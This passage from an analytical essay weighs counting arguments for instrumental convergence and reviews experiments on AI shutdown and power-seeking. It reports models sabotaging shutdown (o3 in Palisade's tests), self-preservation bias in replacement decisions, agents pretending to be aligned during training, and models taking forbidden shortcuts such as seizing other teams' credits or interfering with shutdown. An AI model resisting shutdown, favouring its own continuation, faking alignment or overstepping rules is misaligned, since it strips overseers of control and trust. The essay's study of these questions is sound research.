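The commenter added that a capable enough agent could do well in training whatever its goal, by working out what its trainers want and supplying it. That ability also takes up memory. Suppose that in the 100-bit network, helpfulness takes 30 bits, a slot for an arbitrary goal takes 10, and the machinery for pretending takes d. Then 2^70 settings of the network are helpful and 2^(90 − d) are pretenders, so pretenders outnumber helpful networks only if d is below 20. Nobody knows these lengths for a real network.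 The commenter also accepted that pretending takes more computation than honesty, which makes pretending less likely if training favours networks that reach their answers quickly.

The argument about pretending supports Krakovna and Kramar's assumption better than any other in the dispute. If an agent behaves well in training for strategic reasons, its good behaviour is almost no evidence of what it values elsewhere. But the agent has to understand that it is in training, and the commenter agreed that an agent that plays CoinRun is far from able to do this.

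Another participant cited a different CoinRun result, in which placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek it. A huge number of strange goals would have fitted the altered training equally well, but the agent learned the intended one. If its goal had been drawn uniformly from all those that fitted, the few altered episodes would have barely changed its behaviour in new levels.

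### Choosing what to count

A forum post of May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, traces the dispute to an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

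Each method of drawing the chord is uniform over something different, so the puzzle has no answer until we know which method is used. Similarly, drawing uniformly over reward functions, over short descriptions of goals or over network parameters can give different forecasts for the same agent. The same problem arose with lists of states, but here a real process, training, determines the draw.

A critic of the post replied that friendly goals make up a tiny part of almost any space of goals, unless someone builds friendliness into the choice of space. The post's author answered with an analogy. Presumably only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Evolution produced legs anyway, because it doesn't sample DNA uniformly. The author thinks we don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that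 selects as strongly for not killing people.

Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence but thinks they should carry less weight the further they are from how training works. That rule seems right to me for observers only if they also ask how closely the training resembled the situation in question.

By that standard, a count of reward functions deserves little weight, because training adjusts a network's parameters rather than selecting from a list of reward functions.

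### Whether the agent has a goal at all

The theorem also assumes that the agent learns a goal that works like a reward function. Turner came to doubt this assumption in his own work. In May 2023 he put a warning at the top of his post *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, which had extended the theorems beyond MDPs. He still considered the post correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

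Turner's reason is that the post treats reward as if it were the agent's goal. In many training methods, the agent tries an action, and the training program compares the resulting reward with the predicted reward. If the resulting reward is higher, the program adjusts the network to make that action more likely in similar situations. Reward therefore determines how the network changes, but the network need not represent reward. Even a huge reward for something the agent never tries does not change the network. Turner expected the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they had first understood his later essay on why reward is not what trained agents optimise. He thought his work with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically.

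The warning concerns trained agents. The theory can work well when someone actually draws goals at random. A reader of the same post described an experiment by Beal and Smith in which a chess program gave each position a random score. Versions that searched further ahead consistently beat those that searched less far. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest score, so the program tended to choose moves that gave its pieces more freedom, which is useful in chess.

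Krakovna and Kramar accept that the learned goal may differ from the training reward. But their argument still requires the agent to have something equivalent to a reward function, and to act optimally for it in situations it has never encountered.

Belrose and Pope doubt that as well. They regard goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour, and expect networks to learn many habits that depend on context. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a second network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, the winner might be a plan to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, because it exploits a flaw in the second network's scoring. They see no reason why the system would blackmail the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits, even though it explicitly searches for plans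 with better scores.

If they are right about a given agent, the observer should predict from its habits. An agent in the habit of complying with shutdown requests will probably comply with the next one if it resembles the earlier ones. The example doesn't cover a system that plans over many steps, checks its plans against a good model of the world and corrects them when they fail. Such a system would be much closer to the agent in the theorem.

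### A distribution for a trained agent

Designers can also get the training itself wrong. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's top when the agent let go, so it stood the block on end and let it fall. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. One agent that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

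In all these cases, the agent did something closely related to its training. An observer should therefore give most of the probability to a few simple goals that fit the training, and the rest to goals that treat new states as interchangeable.

Suppose an agent always shut down on request in training, but the requests always came after it had finished its task. Now the operators ask it to shut down halfway through. The observer thinks there is an 80% chance that its goal is to do what the operators ask, and a 15% chance that its goal is to finish the task. The remaining 5% goes to goals that treat the new situation as unrelated to training, for which the theorem with nine rooms gives at least a 9/10 chance of avoiding shutdown. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then at least

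0.15 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 19.5%

A million rooms instead of nine would raise this only to 20%. The observer learns more by looking for things that always occurred together in training, such as the requests and the finished tasks.

The designers could add training episodes in which the request comes halfway through the task. If the agent complies, the goal of finishing the task no longer fits its behavior. Dividing that goal's 15% among the other goals in proportion to their probabilities lowers the minimum probability of avoiding shutdown from 19.5% to about 5%. The same remedy worked in CoinRun. It would not work on an agent that complies only because it knows it is in training, since that agent's goal would fit the extra episodes too. An observer who thinks the agent might be of this kind has to give that possibility a separate share of the probability, which more training of the same kind won't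 reduce.

Even a 5% chance that an agent will refuse to shut down can matter a great deal. The best single prediction is still that the agent will shut down, but if a thousand agents with independently trained goals each have that chance of refusing, about 50 will refuse.

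## Updating and testing a prediction against what agents do

An observer who sees part of what an agent does can revise the forecast for the rest of its behavior. In the eight-state example with independent uniform rewards, a farsighted agent goes right with probability 47.1%, goes left with probability 29.4% and shuts down with probability 23.5%. If the observer learns only that the agent did not shut down, the probabilities of right and left are each divided by their sum, 76.5%, so right rises to 61.6% and left to 38.4%.

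Suppose the agent goes right and settles in the upper state. That state must have a higher reward than shutdown, the right lower state and the left lower state, because the agent could have stayed in any of them. It need not have a higher reward than the left upper state, where the agent couldn't stay. The agent settles in the right upper state with probability 113/480, and that state has the highest of the five rewards with probability 96/480. So in 17/113 of the cases where the agent settles there, or 15%, the left upper state has a higher reward. If the operators rebuild the left room so that the agent can stay in its upper state, and then return the agent to the start, the observer should expect it to go there with probability 15% and back to the right upper state with probability 85%. Under other permutation-invariant distributions without ties, the 15% can be anything from 0 to 20%.

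### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. Its Bayesian form applies Bayes' theorem to reward functions:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The last factor is the distribution the observer chose before seeing the agent act. For a perfect planner and a goal without ties, the probability of the behaviour given the goal is 1 or 0. For an imperfect agent, the usual model of this probability is Boltzmann rationality.

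The noisy Pac-Man agent with a temperature of 5 survives with probability 33%, 76% or 91%, depending on whether death is its best, middle or worst outcome. Before seeing it play, the observer gives survival a probability of 67%. After one survival, the probability that the agent values death most falls from 33% to 17%, and the forecast of survival in the next game rises to 76%, then to 81% after a second survival. If the agent were optimal, a single game would show whether it valued death most.

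What the observer learns from a choice depends on which rewards carry over to the next situation. Suppose an agent can choose shutdown or any of three other states, all with independent uniform rewards, and avoids shutdown. The operators then offer it shutdown again with three new alternatives. If shutdown keeps the same reward, the probability that the agent chooses it falls from 1/4 to 1/7. After n refusals, the probability is 1/(3n + 4), which is about 3% after ten. If the observer instead assumes that shutdown gets a new independent reward each time, the forecast stays at 1/4 however often the agent refuses.

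Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A goal that rewards every state equally fits any behaviour, and impatience can look the same as a dislike of travelling. Watching the agent repeat the same choices doesn't help the observer decide between these explanations, so the original distribution over goals still determines how probable each one is. Watching the agent in a changed environment is more useful. In the rebuilt left room, for example, the agent's choice shows which of the two upper states it values more.

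### One agent is one draw

Watching one agent closely can reveal a lot about its goal, but very little about whether the observer chose the right distribution over goals. Testing the distribution requires observing many agents.

One forecast is that a trained agent with nine rooms to choose from avoids shutdown with probability 9/10, and a rival forecast is 1/2. If one agent avoids shutdown, the evidence favours 9/10 by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. If five independent agents all avoid it, the ratio is 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1, but if one of the five shuts down, the ratio is about 2 to 1. When 9/10 is the true rate, it typically takes about 13 agents to reach 100 to 1.

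These figures assume that each agent's goal is a separate draw. Five copies of one agent all have the same goal, so they provide evidence of only 1.8 to 1. Agents from one training run, or from several runs with the same data and rewards, fall in between. If the correlation between any two agents' behaviour is 0.5, a hundred agents give about as precise an estimate of the rate as two independent ones. Running one language model a thousand times measures that model's behaviour precisely but samples only one trained goal.

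The strength of the evidence also depends on the rival explanation. If nine of ten doors lead to rooms and the tenth leads to shutdown, an agent that picks a door at random also avoids shutdown with probability 9/10, so observing more agents that avoid shutdown can't show that their goals had anything to do with it. The observer can separate the two explanations by swapping the rewards of shutdown and the agent's favourite room. An optimal agent then changes its choice, whereas a random one keeps picking at random.

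An observer can compare forecasts across many situations using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the agent avoids shutdown and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The 0.9 forecast therefore does better on average only if more than 70% of agents avoid shutdown.

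Krakovna and Kramar's theorem gives 9/10 as a minimum probability that an agent avoids shutdown, so only a lower observed rate counts against the theorem's assumptions. If the assumptions hold, the probability that 20 or more of 100 independent agents shut down is at most about 0.2%.

### Simulations with sampled goals

Independent goals are easy to produce in a simulation. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo sampled many of them for agents on small grids. The last part of the series, *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022), places two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 possible joint positions.

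Rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the two agents' goals are unrelated. For each sampled pair of goals, the human agent first learns the best policy in a fixed environment. The AI agent then learns the best policy for its own goal while the human's policy stays frozen. Averaging over the pairs gives each agent's POWER in every joint position, and the table shows how the two POWERs correlate.

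| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals are unrelated. When the agents can't share a cell, the farsighted AI has the most POWER when it is two steps from being able to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed signs of this option only at discount rates above about 0.9. The design favours the AI because it learns its policy against a human who never adapts to it.

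Harris describes the series as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. The simulation draws goals from a chosen distribution and finds the optimal policies for them, so the results are evidence about what follows from those assumptions. They can't show that the agents people build have such goals or plan that well.

Harris and Suo also mapped POWER and did not count where the agents went, and the two can differ greatly. If a very farsighted agent is alone in the maze and each cell's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the agent is equally likely to end up in any of the 31 cells, whether a central junction or a dead end. In a discussion of the work, Harris said that the AI in the corridor example values being able to block the human but prefers to keep its own options open.

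In the same discussion, a reader objected that by this definition babies would have more power than adults, because every decision closes off some options. Harris agreed, and proposed running the agents and plotting their POWER over time. It might first rise, as an agent gathers means that would serve many goals, and then fall as the agent uses them for its own. In an environment without chance, any rise from a single move must shrink towards zero as γ approaches 1. Anything the agent can reach after a move was already reachable before it, so a move can raise POWER only by bringing rewards closer, which matters little to a very farsighted agent. Turner and colleagues also prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the POWERs of neighbouring states differ by at most 1 − γ if the agent can move between them in both directions. At γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.01.

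Gladstone AI has released the code, POWERplay, which mainly estimates POWER. Testing a forecast of where agents go would also require running the policy for each sampled goal and counting the visits.

### Language models and shutdown

Experiments on language models test real trained systems, but it is harder to know why a model behaves a certain way. A model may avoid shutdown because staying on helps it achieve the goal in its instructions. It may also be imitating stories in which machines fight to survive, finishing tasks out of a habit that its training rewarded, or misreading its instructions.

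A test of the theorems should keep the environment the same and vary the goal, including some goals that are best achieved by shutting down. A model that pursues its goal would shut down in those cases, while one that imitates survival stories would not. A habit of finishing tasks is harder to distinguish from pursuit of a goal, because both lead to shutdown whenever shutting down completes the task. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to use goals unlike any that training rewarded.

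The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. In 2025 they had models work through a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown and carried on, and other models did so less often.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reported a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the original set-up, obeying the shutdown meant the model could never submit its answers. The researchers changed the instructions and the timing, and ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

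| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complies at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% covers only immediate compliance. The researchers counted everything else as a failure, so the other 93% was not all sabotage, and the model often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. In 89% of the failures that followed an explicit instruction to comply, the model's reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, a sign that it was treating the situation as a possible test.

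The clearer instructions had the same effect on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. DeepMind's researchers concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions and that this environment is too noisy to measure a mild preference for survival. Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Palisade's wording also worked less well than DeepMind's when DeepMind tried it in its own environment.

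A commenter on the DeepMind post thought this explanation missed the point. The commenter argued that the model saw shutdown would prevent it from finishing, which is the reasoning instrumental convergence describes, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general convergence. Convergence is narrow if a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, and general if reinforcement learning has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought narrow convergence and instruction-following were enough to explain the results. The commenter saw no need for a separate general kind, since the same reasoning would apply to more and more tasks as models improved.

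The commenter is right that the theorems do not assume a separate drive to survive. But the theorems describe what happens across many goals, and this experiment used one kind of task. It varied the priority of shutdown and whether shutdown interfered with the task, and the model's behaviour changed with both. An observer could have predicted this behaviour by giving most of the probability to one goal, "do what the user seems to want most". The perfect compliance rate is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 for that model and wording.

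Evidence from other models supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models it tested could well count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but asks whether the evidence supports the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

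### Survival stories and assigned roles

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which two agents run short of energy and can share it or attack each other. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked under either prompt.

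These percentages match five out of six trials and one out of six. If there were only six trials per prompt, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The drop is also easier to explain by imitation than by pursuit of a fixed goal, because calling the situation a game changes the kind of story but not the consequences within it. Neither prompt gives the agent a different goal to which survival is irrelevant.

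Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead of open resistance. They told a model that it was a deployed system facing replacement by a slightly better one, and asked whether to make the change. They then gave it the same test scores but told it that it was the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system but replacing it when it plays the new one.

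Across 1,000 scenarios, the rates of 23 models ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the models exceeded 40%. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also make the opposite reversal 25% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues found that reversal extremely rare. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better. In those cases, models often invented costs of switching when playing the old system and dismissed those costs when playing the new one.

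The team tried adding sentences to the prompt for two versions of the model Qwen3-30B.

| Added to the prompt | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

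Migliarini and colleagues interpret the rate that remains after a direct instruction to accept replacement as a sign of a robust objective that competes with instructions. Imitation would also explain it, since a model cast as one of two rival products may argue for that product as a salesperson would. The reasoning version's rate is lower when the model is told about the evaluation, which also suggests that it adjusts its answers to what a tester would want.

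The theorems do not predict a high rate here. If an agent wants its company to have the best software, being replaced by a better system serves that goal, so an optimal agent with that goal would give the same answer in both roles. The experiment varied the role but kept the same goal, which was to make a good upgrade decision. A high rate therefore shows that a model departs from the stated goal, but not which other goal it has, if any. A low rate does not prove good judgement either. In comparisons based on real test scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores.

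### Following one model through training

One might expect convergent behaviour to increase during reinforcement learning if this training produces agents that pursue goals. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on 16 saved versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers first trained it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and coding, where a program can check the result. Each version answered the same 76 questions about situations such as facing shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judged whether the answers contained instrumental reasoning.

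The rate of instrumental answers was 25.0% after training on examples and 38.2% after training on preferences. It reached 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 17.1% by step 1,375 and 11.8% in the final version. The peak may be partly noise, since the rates at the neighbouring checkpoints were 34.2% and 38.2%. The overall fall is better supported, because 13 answers changed from instrumental to not instrumental between the end of training on examples and the final version, while three changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

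The judging is less reliable. A second judge model agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak. Two judges who each labelled 46% of answers instrumental at random would agree about half the time. Alparslan and colleagues therefore advise caution about the absolute rates.

The 16 versions come from a single training run, so they are only one sample of the goals that training could produce. The study varied the stage of training, not the goal, and it examined written answers instead of actions. The same fall would appear if the model had learned to give more suitable answers to such questions without becoming less inclined to seek power. The results are still evidence against the simple forecast that more reinforcement learning always produces more convergent behaviour.

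### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran the most informative experiment so far, reported in *Instrumental Choices*. They placed ten models in realistic computer workspaces and gave them office tasks, such as keeping a cloud-computing budget from running out or finishing an analysis before someone retires the machine. Each of the seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with a shutdown. A program then checks the state of the workspace to determine whether the model took the shortcut.

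The same eight conditions apply to every task. With ten models, seven tasks and three repetitions, there are 210 runs per condition.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical success and existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
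| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), but in 18 of those runs the rules permitted it. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, models took it in only 17 of 840 runs (2.0%).

Of these experiments, the comparison between the two permitted conditions comes closest to the logic of the theorems. Models took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it was not. A model that merely imitated power-hungry machines would have been less likely to stop taking the shortcut when it was useless. The effect of blocking the official procedure also fits an instrumental explanation, since the shortcut was then the only way to finish.

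A trained habit of completing tasks would explain both results equally well. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and found that in 83 the model took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those, it had tried the official procedure first. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user's interests. Misunderstanding explains some cases, since vague rules raised the count from 4 to 14. But in 69 of the 83 cases, the model had opened a document stating the relevant rule or limit before it acted. In a follow-up that gave the two Gemini models a blocked procedure, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. An approved way to report the problem had the same effect.

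The 210 runs in each condition are far from independent. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases and three of the tasks for 73, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The 5.1% average would therefore be a wrong estimate for most of the individual models. Tarsney also expects convergence to become more predictive when near-absolute power is available, and the workspaces offer nothing close to that.

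The goal varies between the seven tasks, but so do the workspace and the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that their evidence does not by itself establish convergence across final goals. To test for it, an experimenter would keep one workspace and draw goals at random from a list. The list would include some goals that the shortcut or a shutdown would serve and some that they would hinder. The experimenter would write down a forecast for each goal beforehand and compare its score with the score of a forecast that ignores the goal.

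Even this would test only how well the model pursues the goals in its prompt. The experimenter chooses those goals, so the results can't show how often training produces each kind. To measure that, someone would have to train many agents independently and put each in the same new situation, which is much more expensive than running one model many times.
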